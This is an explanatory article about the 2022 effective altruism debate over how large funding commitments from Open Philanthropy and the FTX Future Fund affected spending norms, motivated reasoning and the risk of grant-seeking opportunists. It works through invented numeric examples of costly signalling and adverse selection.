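# The 2022 debate over abundant effective altruist funding and its effect on incentives

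## Where the money came from and what it paid for

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with time and money. In 2022 its members publicly debated, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum, how a large increase in funding was affecting the movement. Two groups of donors together expected to give away tens of billions of dollars. Some members feared that this wealth encouraged lavish spending, attracted people who mainly wanted grants and made people slower to question where the money went. Others thought the movement was more likely to fail by spending too little, too slowly. The same donors funded much of the world's work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, so the debate was also about how that young field would grow and whom it would attract.

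Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty. According to Axios's *Effective altruism* (2022), the founding idea was that if $4,000 can save a life in Uganda, through something as simple as mosquito nets, a person ought to send it there rather than spend it on travel, restaurants or art. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, turned this idea into recommendations by estimating lives saved per dollar. Over time, many of the most committed members adopted longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, for example from AI catastrophe, is a key moral priority. In the movement's 2019 survey, 18% of the most engaged respondents worked on AI, more than on any other cause, while 6% worked on global poverty.

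### The donors

For most of the 2010s, the movement's one very large source of money was Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who gave through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) that EA donors gave about $416 million a year around 2019, of which Open Philanthropy supplied some $260 million. Global health received $185 million and work on risks from AI $40 million.

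Longtermist causes depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy. Todd guessed that other donors gave about $30 million a year to longtermist work and to building the effective altruism movement. His categories for those purposes (AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks, other long-term work, and the movement's infrastructure) total roughly $120 million, so about three-quarters of the money came from Open Philanthropy. He called the figures extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

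Sam Bankman-Fried was the second source. At 20 he had set out to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as he could to donate it, and he later founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021), Todd added up everything donors had committed to EA causes and got $46.1 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion. The rest came from GiveWell's other donors, smaller cryptocurrency donors and people who had signed giving pledges.

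The entries add up to the total, but one looks too high. Todd valued the GiveWell donors' $100 million a year at $3.3 billion using a 4% discount rate, which actually gives $2.5 billion. That error is small compared with his own warning that the total "could easily be off by $10 billion". A bigger weakness is that 85% of the total came from two entries, each combining a Forbes estimate of one man's wealth, mostly in shares, with a guess about how much he would give away. Todd estimated that the total had still grown more than fourfold since 2015, while donors were giving away only about 1% of it a year.

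Bankman-Fried's fortune kept growing. Forbes put it at about $9 billion in April 2021 and $16.2 billion that July. By May 2022 it was $24 billion, a figure that William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, used in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) to show how much funding had changed. He recalled that Open Philanthropy's potential assets had been $14 billion two years earlier. Those assets then rose, as Todd's figure shows, before falling. In November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, acknowledged a fall over the previous year in remarks that Nuño Sempere quoted in *Measure is unceasing* (2022). Bankman-Fried's fortune therefore probably exceeded Open Philanthropy's potential assets for a few months in 2022.

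Bankman-Fried also planned to give money away faster. On 28 February 2022 his foundation announced the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker, in a tweet reproduced by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. It listed the safe development of artificial intelligence first among its interests, set no limit on the size of requests, and gave discretionary budgets to "regrantors", who would make grants on their own judgement. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was on the team.

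*FTX Future Fund and longtermism*, a Forum post from the same year, assumed that Open Philanthropy would soon give $1 billion a year, including $200 million to longtermist work, and that other longtermist donors would add another $40 million, for a longtermist total of about $240 million. The Future Fund's minimum would have raised that total by two-fifths, and its maximum was more than four times the total. According to *Future Fund*, an entry in the Forum's encyclopaedia, the fund made grants worth around $100 million before FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed.

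When a reader asked what the new fund would add, Beckstead replied that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that its background worldview was very similar. He hoped that open applications, regrantors and prizes would find projects that would not otherwise have happened. Two sets of grantmakers with much the same outlook controlled most of the money available to AI safety researchers outside universities and companies.

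### The funding overhang

Members called this a funding overhang, meaning money that donors have committed to a cause but that nobody yet knows how to spend well. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, described it as a mismatch between the flow of people willing to do projects and the flow of money available to pay for them. When the flows are in balance, more of either gets more work done. In an overhang there is too much money for the number of people, so most new money funds nothing that year and is saved or goes to another area. An extra dollar may raise salaries but barely changes how many people work on the problem, whereas an extra capable person can usually find funding without displacing anyone. Many academic fields have the opposite problem, with far more qualified applicants than posts. Cotton-Barratt thought longtermist work had been in overhang for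 a while, though not ten years earlier.

Todd had put numbers on the idea, which he described as "semi-made-up". He supposed that EA donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and that they can draw 2% of their capital every year for ever without running it down. The overhang is the gap between the two:

overhang per year = (2% × capital) − (30% × members × $100,000)

Todd's round figures for 2015, $10 billion and 2,500 members, give an income of $200 million, a wage bill of $75 million and an overhang of $125 million. His figures for 2021, $50 billion and 7,500 members, give an income of $1 billion, a wage bill of $225 million and an overhang of $775 million. Membership had tripled, while the overhang had grown sixfold. The result depends heavily on the 2% figure, which Todd thought might be very conservative; at 4%, the 2021 overhang would be nearly $1.8 billion. The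 calculation also assumes that only the wages of the movement's own members are worth funding. Donors who can pay outsiders to do the work do not face that limit, which is the main reason the overhang varied so much between causes.

In global health, a donor can easily hire outsiders. Nurses and logistics staff do not need a background in moral philosophy, large charities already exist, and direct cash transfers to poor households could absorb billions. Outsiders are harder to use for community building, meaning paid or volunteer work to recruit and support people who may work on EA causes, because people who do not believe in the movement are poorly placed to recruit for it. In *The growth of effective altruism*, an October 2021 talk published by 80,000 Hours, Todd made the same point about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, because there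 was little existing field to hire from. Biosecurity fell somewhere between, since conventional specialists were already working on it. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an 80,000 Hours profile, counted only about 300 people working directly on AI safety.

Todd's estimates for 2019 show the pattern, although at first they seem to show the reverse. The last column shows his money figures divided by his head counts.

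| Cause | Money given per year | Highly engaged members working on it | Money per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million | 133 | $1.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 96 | $430,000 |
| Farm animal welfare | $55 million | 221 | $250,000 |
| AI | $40 million | 430 | $93,000 |
| Community building, cause prioritisation, rationality | $26 million | 885 | $29,000 |

Spending per member was lowest in the causes with the overhang, which is consistent with an overhang being unspent money. Donors with billions of dollars and a strong interest in the long-run future were finding only about $40 million of AI work a year to fund, while global health money was spent through people who had no connection with the movement.

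The table also suggests that the movement did not lack willing people. Todd located the shortage in particular roles: researchers with ideas for large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. This shortage also made junior posts scarce. The advertisements he counted imply about 240 supporting roles a year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members who wanted one. Grants, like jobs, were hard to get despite the overhang of money. MacAskill reported that the Future Fund turned down over 95% of the applications to its open call. With some 1,700 applications, that means fewer than 85 succeeded.

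For that reason Todd came to regret the phrase "funding overhang". In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (2022), he proposed talking instead about the funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar that a project must show to get a grant. He argued that extra money always does some good, but that the amount of good varies. GiveWell's bar was about ten times the value of a cash transfer in 2015, fell to seven in 2021 and rose to eight in 2022 as markets dropped and GiveWell found more good charities than it had expected. For longtermist work, he guessed that the bar was ten units in 2015, two at its lowest and then three. If that guess is roughly right, the bar in AI safety and related causes had fallen by a factor of three to five, while the bar in global health had fallen by 20 to 30 percent. Global health was not short of money either. MacAskill thought that GiveWell would have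 more funding than gaps to fill even if it lowered its bar to five times cash.

A funding overhang changes how much a person is worth to a funder. In 2021 Todd said a new donor would have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, before he valued them as much as one more well-suited person in a leading role. Anyone who accepts a valuation like that will think a few thousand dollars is a very cheap way to get a promising student interested in AI safety.

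### From baguettes to retreats

The movement had earlier been frugal. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of its central organisations, rented its first office in 2013. MacAskill described it as a badly lit basement room in an Oxford estate agent's, where about a dozen people normally worked. An early donor's first reaction was to ask whether it was legal. Lunch every day was budget baguettes and plain hummus. Starting salaries were £15,000 a year before tax, and CEA could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings. One of its first major gifts was $10,000 from Julia Wise, a prison social worker, which was a significant fraction of her annual pay. At meet-ups, ordinary members would share their discomfort about eating in expensive restaurants when a good charity could have used the money.

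By the spring of 2022, university chapters were paying for weekly restaurant dinners to get students talking. New student groups heard that an all-expenses-paid retreat was among the most useful things they could run. EA organisations paid student organisers for their time and flew them to conferences, sometimes across the Atlantic. A visitor programme paid for stays in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. CEA's London conference that April drew about 1,400 people, more than any previous EA event. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme that offered 100 talented high-school students scholarships of $50,000 each.

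Pay also changed, but unevenly. Nathan Young, a regular Forum writer who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, wrote in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) that it was "pretty surreal" that he could consider applying for a salary five times as high. A commenter on his post wrote that Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, had only just raised its executive director's salary to about $94,000, while Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, was advertising several mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000. Another commenter thought the gap was natural because AI safety groups competed with technology companies for staff.

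### The posts, March to September 2022

Young's post, published by 31 March, started the public debate. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* followed on 4 April, and by 6 April readers were discussing *The Vultures Are Circling*, a warning about insincere grant applicants. On 12 April George Rosenfeld published *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, which drew nearly 190 comments and shaped much of the later debate.

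The debate was busiest in May. Caroline Ellison, who helped run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and gave to his foundation, wrote about trading money for time on 5 May. MacAskill's essay on the funding situation appeared on 10 May, and fifteen minutes later Beckstead posted clarifications of how the Future Fund made grants. Both men were helping to give away FTX's money at the time. Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* followed on 12 May and Ben Kuhn's post on grift on 14 May. Linch Zhang wrote about his lessons as a junior grantmaker on 23 May, a writer using the name Marisa wrote about drifting values on 24 May, and Oliver Habryka published a memo on funding and trust on 28 May.

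In July the debate turned to vocabulary, with posts by Cotton-Barratt (on 10 July) and Todd. By 11 September readers of LessWrong, a forum with many of the same members, were commenting on *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

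## The worry about appearances and motivated reasoning

Nathan Young welcomed the new money but felt uneasy about it. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* he thanked Bankman-Fried for earning so much and giving it away. He said most of his own feelings were probably not rational, but wrote them down because they were affecting what he did. He had seen little evidence that the Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's own groups and projects, had lowered its standards for ordinary grants. But small sums seemed easier to get. Several people had contacted him about money from regranting budgets, and he guessed that a typical member could raise $10,000 more easily than a year before, though he said this might have more to do with him than with the fund.

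Young's anxiety was partly about himself, since he sometimes distrusted any organisation willing to fund him. He also worried about how outsiders saw effective altruists, because he felt like the richest person on a street and did not want the press to call members spendthrifts or grifters. Members joked that the answer to any plan, even learning to rollerblade, was to apply to the Future Fund. Young found this funny but unhelpful, because it suggested that the fund would pay for anything.

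He also set up a poll on Polis, a tool that groups respondents by how similarly they vote. One reader of the results described two groups. In the first, 88% found it "a bit unnerving" that there was so much more money, compared with 31% in the second. The first group had several worries, including the power of a few funders and the loss of personal sacrifice as part of the movement. The reader concluded, from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, that people were worried about money in general rather than any particular use of it.

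### Spending that passes the test and still does harm

Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, argued that a purchase can pass a cost-benefit test and still do damage that the test leaves out. He wrote that retreats, dinners and flights probably brought in enough people to justify their cost and should probably continue, but he saw damage to how the movement looked and to how its members reasoned.

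He reported being asked whether flying him across the Atlantic to a conference was really a good use of charitable money, and whether the movement seriously believed that a weekend in an Airbnb for privileged students was the best thing to buy. He was answering such questions more often than the old objections about whether charities can be compared. Many people concluded that the spending was wasteful and self-serving. The complaints came from committed group members as well as critics, and from a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. If people like that student stay away, the movement unintentionally loses those who care most about thrift.

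Newcomers heard that the movement had more money than it could spend well, but they could see that malaria and extreme poverty still existed, and this contradiction was especially hard to explain to them. Rosenfeld feared that people who arrived through global health or animal welfare would leave. Julia Wise replied, much as MacAskill would, that GiveWell was not short of money. Her reply answers the charge of neglect, but newcomers who left early would not hear it.

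He also borrowed the unilateralist's curse, an idea longtermists apply to catastrophic risks. When many people can each act alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. Even if most funders were careful about appearances, one extravagant grant could still produce a bad headline. The movement did attract such criticism. One commenter on Young's post mentioned a video attacking a congressional candidate from the movement over support from Bankman-Fried. Another, under Rosenfeld's post, quoted the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had remarked on the 80,000 Hours podcast that flying to effective altruism conferences did not sound much like effective altruism, which he had associated with giving the airfare away.

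### The first-year student

The argument about motivated reasoning starts from a change in what joining effective altruism required. A few years earlier, joining usually meant promising to give away much of one's income and defending ideas that most people instinctively dislike, so those who joined had probably thought hard and become convinced. By 2022 there were other reasons to join.

Rosenfeld asked his readers to imagine a first-year university student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to the movement, and becomes curious. She looks for ways to get involved and learns that if she starts a longtermist group, organisations will pay her for her time, fly her to conferences and give her whatever resources she can use. No other student society offers anything as good. Rosenfeld asked how much time she would spend testing the central claims of longtermism,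 and how likely she would be to walk away if she were not quite sure of them.

Without lying to anyone, she has an incentive to dismiss her doubts, because acting on them would mean losing the pay and the travel. People in that position tend towards motivated reasoning, in which they reach the conclusion that suits their interests while believing they are impartial. Rosenfeld pointed out that he was sceptical when friends at Goldman Sachs told him they worked there to improve the world, and he saw no reason to exempt his own side. He cited psychology experiments on money and judgement, but his direct evidence was anecdotal. He had met several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but pursued the money anyway, and he had heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be members to get a free trip.

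He thought longtermism was particularly exposed because it had the most funding, the most complex philosophy and the weakest feedback of any area in the movement. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can find out within a few years whether fewer children are dying, but someone working to prevent a catastrophe decades away may never learn whether the work helped. A mistake could therefore last a long time even if nobody had a financial reason to overlook it. Careful grantmakers might catch such mistakes, but members would then be relying on the judgement of a few funders, and the people those funders paid might hesitate to criticise them.

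A commenter named Michael Chen pointed out that new student groups of every kind could get these benefits, not just longtermist ones, so the student in the example had no need to profess longtermism to be flown to a conference. He thought the pressure was subtler. Spending so much on free food and flights was hard to defend if one's priority was helping people alive today, so an organiser who had accepted them had a reason to prefer longtermism, which could justify the spending.

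Another commenter was choosing between three internships (in mental health, catastrophic risk and global health research) and a period of independent study. One internship paid £11,000 more than the other options, and he found it difficult not to let that influence him. A reader called Larks replied that it should, since the higher pay was evidence that donors thought the organisation more important and that the organisation valued him more. If that is right, some of what looks like bias is a sensible response to information. But a third commenter observed that the information is only as good as the judgement of the few large grantmakers who set the pay. Larks's argument therefore leads back to Rosenfeld's point about how much depended on them.

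### What Rosenfeld proposed

Rosenfeld offered his remedies without much confidence, and none of them would have cut spending sharply. Several dealt with appearances. Groups could publish rough cost-benefit analyses of retreats and dinners, and someone could explain which parts of the movement had money and what it could not buy. Funders could agree on common policies with appearances in mind. Organisers could book flights earlier and choose cheaper hotels. Instead of presenting grants as rich people offering to pay for something, they could also explain why the work mattered and why cost should not prevent anyone from doing it. Trevor Levin, who helped to run Harvard's group, called the last suggestion the most clearly correct and practical.

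Other proposed remedies were meant to protect people's judgement. Funders could state that a travel grant did not oblige anyone to agree with them, and could pay for more criticism of how they used their money. Members could return to giving away a significant share of their income, so that people did not come to associate doing good mainly with receiving money. They could also keep in mind how many lives global health charities might have saved with the money spent on a speculative longtermist project.

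The proposals on appearances are cheap and would probably help, but they would barely change the student's situation. A funder can truthfully tell her that her flight does not depend on her opinions, but she will still lose her paid role if she decides that the group should not exist. A habit of giving would do more, because it would restore some of the cost of membership.

### How frugality worked as a signal

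Three days after the post appeared, Benjamin Todd explained the problem differently. He wrote that members had used frugality as a "hard-to-fake signal of altruism", and that the signal no longer worked. Such an act, known as a costly signal, shows sincerity because it is harder for an insincere person to perform.

Some invented numbers show how a norm of frugality can keep uncommitted people out of the movement. Suppose that belonging is worth 5 to anyone, in friendship, purpose and useful contacts. Living frugally is a loss of 2 for a committed person, who would like the money to go to charity anyway, and a loss of 10 for an uncommitted person. People join if they gain overall. The committed person gains 5 − 2 = 3 and joins, while the uncommitted person would end up at 5 − 10 = −5 and stays away. Members need not question anyone about motives, because only committed people have a reason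 to join.

If both are also offered free travel worth 8 to each, the committed person gains 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 and the uncommitted person gains 5 + 8 − 10 = 3. Both then join, so an observer can no longer infer anything about commitment from membership.

Frugality separates the two people as long as membership and perks together are worth more than 2 and less than 10, so perks worth less than 5 do not spoil the signal. Regular flights might spoil it, but a free lunch would not. If members stop living frugally altogether, joining no longer carries the cost of frugality, and both people join even without perks.

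Todd also thought the old signal had turned away people the movement should have wanted, including those with children or from poor families. The table adds such a person, who is committed but loses 7 by living frugally. Each entry is that person's gain or loss from joining.

| | Committed | Committed, with dependants | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perks | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Perks worth 3 to everyone | 6 | 1 | −2 |
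| Free travel worth 8 to everyone | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Gift to charity worth 8 to the committed only | 11 | 6 | −5 |

Strict frugality excludes both the parent and the uncommitted person, modest support admits only the parent, and lavish support admits both. On these numbers, Todd and Rosenfeld are both right, but about different amounts of money.

The last row represents a suggestion from the commenter weeatquince to offer perks that only altruists would want. The first event weeatquince attended had promised free wine and a donation to charity for each guest. The donation attracted weeatquince, and the wine attracted a friend who did not stay involved. Linch Zhang pointed out that if the donation comes from donors who would have given the money to good causes anyway, someone who thinks carefully about impact will see that attending changes nothing. The donation then has no value to the people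 it should attract, and the last row becomes the same as the first.

### The case against frugality

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has since worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the highest-rated reply to Rosenfeld. When he first encountered the movement, its reluctance to pay for retreats, student groups and good salaries bothered him, because the case for paying seemed strong. He suspected that members were acting the way they imagined an altruistic person would, without working out what would help most. He would have taken them more seriously if they had spent more. He did not claim to know whether his reaction was more common than the one Rosenfeld described.

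Ryan Carey added that past frugality had kept away most people who disliked it, so anyone who asked current members about spending would overestimate how much outsiders valued thrift. Young's poll and complaints from within student groups may be skewed in the same way.

Ben West reported that when he was hiring, fewer candidates asked why the salary was so high than asked why it was not far above market rates if the work was so important. His experience is better evidence than a guess, but applicants are likely to care about salary, and people put off by high pay may never have applied.

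These replies show that thrift also damages appearances among people the movement wanted to recruit. They do not settle which effect is larger, which probably varies with the audience. Sonia Albrecht, a student at the University of California, Davis, wrote that her left-wing peers would have dismissed her as a moderate Democrat if she had not lived frugally.

Readers of Young's post had already argued about pay. Jack Lewars worried that organisations were advertising entry-level jobs at salaries that other charities would pay a chief executive, and that the movement might end up paying more for exactly the same work. Another reader traced the disagreement to two views of the movement. People who saw it as a support network for those burdened by the world's problems had reason to distrust high salaries, because the truly committed would give away the excess and the money would attract others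 who did not care. People who saw it as a professional effort to recruit the rest of the world wanted jobs that could compete with those at a hedge fund. The reader preferred the second view, as did, in effect, everyone who wanted to relax the old signal to admit more able people.

Money could also widen access. Jan-Willem van Putten pointed out that people from poorer families often grow up believing they must secure their own finances first, and that some had given up on careers in the movement for that reason. A commenter called Bessemer12 agreed about salaries and scholarships but thought that luxury had the opposite effect on people with relatives in financial trouble. Bessemer12 had also decided against a career in finance or consulting, and had taken the perks there as a sign that the work had nothing else to recommend it.

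Most of this was anecdote, as a commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast complained. Rosenfeld's statement that many members felt uncomfortable rested on two blog posts and the mixed comments beneath them, and repeating a few remarks could create the impression of a consensus. Levin answered with the only survey figures in the discussion. After a free retreat that spring, Harvard's group had asked participants how uncomfortable the spending had made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 who completed the survey gave a mean answer of 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. One person answered 9 but also gave 9 out of 10 for whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the movement, and Levin accepted that this person might have read the scale backwards. The result suggests that the spending did not alienate those who came, but it doesn't measure how many people stayed away because of it,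 a limit Levin recognised when he warned about the sample.

Several people thought that the movement had lost more by saving money than by spending it, a concern that MacAskill developed a month later. Zhang said that he had not noticed his own worst attempts to save money at the time. He had skipped an event because he assumed the bus would take four hours, without considering a taxi. When a commenter described a party at which members had wasted hundreds of pounds' worth of food, Zhang replied that Open Philanthropy had spent about $200 million on criminal justice reform, more than on all its community building, and that choosing a less effective cause wasted far more than uneaten food did. He also estimated that the guests' time was worth $50 a minute, assuming thirty people at $100 an hour. Another reader objected that few of them would otherwise have been working, and Zhang cut the estimate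 to about $15.

Arguments of this kind can justify almost any expense if nobody looks for a cheaper way to get the same result. Peter Wallich recalled that another member had offered him about $140 in taxi fares to meet in person. The member only had half an hour of prepared questions, and a video call worked perfectly well. Even if the answers were worth $140, nobody needed to pay that much for them. Levin had seen organisers correctly decide that saving $10 on food was not worth half an hour of a group meeting, and then refuse to spend a few hours of one person's time to save thousands. Adam Gleave noticed groups arranging retreats with less than two weeks' notice for no clear reason, which raised the price of flights and, more importantly, left too little time to plan a good event.

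These replies address whether the spending was worthwhile, which Rosenfeld had already largely accepted. They do not answer his claim that worthwhile spending can still look self-serving, and they make his claim about judgement slightly more plausible. Garrison, a commenter who had left the charity GiveDirectly to become a journalist, observed that people can easily value their own time so highly that almost any purchase seems justified.

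### New signals

Todd wanted to replace frugality with signals closer to what the movement cared about. He suggested intense interest in how to do good, a strict focus on the most important problem, a willingness to try ambitious projects that might fail, and giving away at least 10% of one's income. He admitted that it was difficult to find signals that were both hard to fake and easy to explain.

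In the example above, free travel makes membership worth 13 to the uncommitted person, so a new signal has to cost that person more than 13 to keep them out. Interest in ideas is a poor signal because clever people may enjoy the discussions for their own sake. A commenter called Agrippa made this objection, noting that one could discuss ideas endlessly "without ever helping a person". Risky projects look like a better signal. Chana Messinger thought that accepting possible failure and an insecure career was itself a sacrifice, although a generous grant would remove much of the insecurity. A pledge to give away a tenth of one's income is easy to check and costs an uncommitted person money every year. It also allows a comfortable life, which addresses Todd's concern about people with families.

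Zachary Brown argued that outsiders who hear that a community is altruistic can reasonably ask for acts that self-interest does not explain equally well. He suggested that the movement honour people who had made exceptional sacrifices as well as clever researchers, and perhaps invite someone who had held an effective hunger strike to give a keynote speech. Others wanted less visible checks. Weeatquince proposed that employers look for evidence of kindness when hiring and promoting, and that outsiders review what organisations had achieved.

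Another answer was to change the kind of spending. Garrison recommended reimbursing work expenses generously without paying very high salaries, so that money went to things that helped people do more. Ozy, a writer whose views appear in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), made a similar distinction in early 2024. Ozy supported good pay and accepted that efficient spending does not always look frugal. Ozy's objection to showy spending was that people want travel, adventure and famous company for their own sake, so a reasonable observer may wonder about the spender's motives. A larger table at a student fair, one of Todd's examples of a sensible purchase, has no such personal appeal.

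All these signals help separate committed people from those who want the benefits, which answers the part of Rosenfeld's worry that concerns who joins. But his student could take the pledge, live modestly and care a great deal about doing good, and still never examine longtermism closely, because her work, travel and place in the movement all depended on her accepting it.

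## The worry that grants attract opportunists

Rosenfeld's first-year student is sincere, even if her pay and travel affect her judgement. In the same weeks, other members worried that the large grants would lead people who did not share the movement's aims to learn to sound as if they did. CitizenTen, a newcomer to the Forum, expected this to make grants worse. Ben Kuhn, who was trying to prevent a similar problem at the organisation where he worked, thought such people could end up running almost everything. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, feared that long-standing members would no longer be able to trust anyone new.

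### Pretending to care

In *The Vultures Are Circling*, CitizenTen (2022) claimed to know of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with grants of six or seven figures. CitizenTen did not object to these grants and praised the movement for taking risks that most institutions avoid, but worried that word of the money had spread. People online were telling one another that they had won a grant by pretending to care about some cause, or that anyone who mentioned community building would be "thrown bags of money". CitizenTen had heard of Discord servers where people discussed how to game the application process. Prizes such as the Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 scholarship gave them a strong reason to try.

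The post described this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A grantmaker cannot see directly whether an applicant cares about preventing pandemics, so they look for things that people who care tend to do, such as reading the right books and proposing a sensible project. These are good evidence as long as nobody gains much by imitating them. Once imitation can earn a year's salary, more people will learn to do it, and the same behaviour becomes weaker evidence. CitizenTen expected the number of mistaken grants to rise however good the interviews were, and expected funders to find fewer of the rare, very large successes that had justified taking risks.

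CitizenTen thought that the obvious remedies would do more harm than the problem. Stricter standards would make EA funders as cautious as everyone else. Loyalty tests would drive out people who disagreed with the movement's views, and so damage its thinking. Refusing to fund young people would waste some exceptional talent. The post offered no remedy of its own, but asked readers to look for one while the problem was still small.

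Commenters asked how common the behaviour was. CitizenTen apologised for the alarming tone, said the behaviour was "not yet very common at all", and described the evidence as "hearsay, anecdotes" and conversations. CitizenTen had already written in the post that sincere members far outnumbered the others. CitizenTen accepted that writing about the problem could make it worse, since opportunists could learn from a public account where to find easy money.

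One reader replied that the claim was plausible enough to be worth discussing, which seems fair. Many people knew about the money, and some probably tried to get it under false pretences. But remarks in chat rooms, some of which may have been boasts, cannot show how many opportunists applied or how many succeeded.

At least one first-hand account from that spring is evidence to the contrary. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Ivy Mazzola described applying to the Future Fund in mid-March for a salary to build up the local group in Austin, Texas, work Mazzola had been doing unpaid for about 20 hours a week. The fund passed the application to the EA Infrastructure Fund, whose staff contacted Mazzola's references, held an interview and rejected the application on 15 April. One refusal proves little about the whole system, but it shows that mentioning community building was not always enough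 to get a grant.

### How opportunists could take over

Kuhn thought the largest risk was grift, in which people get money by pretending to share the funder's aims. He thought Rosenfeld and MacAskill had both overlooked it because they focused on appearances and on the judgement of well-meaning people.

Kuhn expected the share of money going to grift to keep rising until it took nearly all of it, unless the movement did something to prevent this. If the share stayed at half, the movement would do half as much good, which is a modest loss when the best projects may be many times better than typical ones.

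He based this on what happens in large companies, drawing on *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers by the sociologist Robert Jackall. Some managers care most about the company's goals and others about their own promotion. The second group wins more promotions because its members work at winning them. Once in charge, they try to remove colleagues who put the company first, since those colleagues are hard to predict and may expose them. Senior managers may not notice, because they get most of their information from the people directly below them, who can leave out anything that reflects badly on themselves.

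One of Kuhn's friends had worked at a company where almost everyone considered one group impossible to work with. When the group's manager came up for promotion, several senior people from other groups signed a memo saying promoting him would be a disaster. The company refused the promotion, then approved it in the next round. Kuhn believed the manager and his allies had fed the decision-maker enough bad information to change the outcome.

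Kuhn expected the same process in effective altruism. Opportunists would be better at acquiring money and power because they wanted nothing else, and they would favour one another because fellow opportunists were less likely to expose them. Many sincere people would dislike working in such a movement and leave.

His conclusion depends on assumptions like those in this invented example. Suppose a movement has 90 sincere members and 10 opportunists, and in each round of grants and appointments the number of opportunists grows by 30% while the number of sincere members falls by 10%. The ratio of opportunists to sincere members then grows by about 44% every round. After six rounds the two groups are about equal in size, and after twelve about 90% of the members are opportunists.

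Now suppose that funders identify and drop a fraction *d* of the opportunists in each round. The ratio keeps growing only if

1.3 × (1 − *d*) > 0.9

which means that *d* must be below about 31%. If funders catch more than that, the opportunists dwindle. Kuhn's argument therefore needs detection to be poor, and his point about information is meant to show why it would be. The more opportunists there are in positions of influence, the more of them can mislead the people who should be catching them, so *d* falls as their numbers rise. On this reading, a movement with few opportunists might keep them few for a long time, while one that had let in too many could not recover.

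Kuhn's evidence was thin, as he partly acknowledged. He had heard several people mention third parties who said you could get free things by saying the right few words. He had also spoken to someone with substantial funding from one or more very large EA donors, who admitted that the case for the work was weak by the donors' own stated values. Kuhn thought the work would still be extremely valuable if it succeeded. The case shows that large donors could be persuaded to fund something outside their aims, but it doesn't show that they were being cheated.

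Kuhn could recall the movement expelling one grifter, an organisation called Intentional Insights, and noted how much of other people's time it took to establish the facts. False claims take longer to refute than to make, so a few dishonest people can keep many honest ones busy. Even so, he thought more funding was probably very good overall. He was much surer that there was a problem than of any solution.

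One commenter doubted that opportunists could rise as he described. Saying the right things might win a small first grant, but later grants would require results, and someone who delivered results might no longer count as an opportunist. Another found it more believable that opportunists would make up perhaps 25% than nearly 100%, because members checked one another's work and anyone who wanted to cheat people could earn more elsewhere. A third thought that established organisations, whose leaders had been around large sums of money for years, could grow several times over without losing their values.

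How well the comparison with companies holds depends on how the movement's organisations relate to each other. Kuhn argued that small organisations resist the process for a while, because information travels through them by simple routes and there is less to steal. A reader asked whether many small, independent EA organisations would be safer than a few big ones, but noted that staff often moved between EA organisations and talked constantly. The organisations also relied on the same few funders. In these respects the movement was more like one large company, even though its organisations were legally separate, which supports Kuhn's argument.

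### A market for lemons

Habryka had described his version of this worry a few days before Kuhn's post, in two long comments, drawn from an internal memo, on MacAskill's essay. He feared that abundant money would turn the movement into "a market for lemons".

The phrase comes from a 1970 article by the economist George Akerlof about used cars, in which a lemon is a bad car. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good. A good one is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $2,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Only the owners know which kind they have. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind will pay at most the average, $7,000. The owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they keep them, even though buyers would pay more than that for a car they knew was good. Buyers then realise that only lemons remain and offer at most $4,000. Economists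 call this adverse selection.

In Habryka's argument, the scarce resource was trust. Members of a small, poor movement could assume that newcomers shared their aims, because there was little other reason to join. If many newcomers want money and members cannot tell them from the sincere ones, members will treat every newcomer with the caution the average one deserves. This may discourage sincere newcomers, who then go elsewhere, leaving a larger share who came for money. In a comment on CitizenTen's post, someone in their first job at an EA organisation had described what would be lost. People there could work easily with strangers from separate organisations because they assumed one another's good faith, which outsiders found hard to believe.

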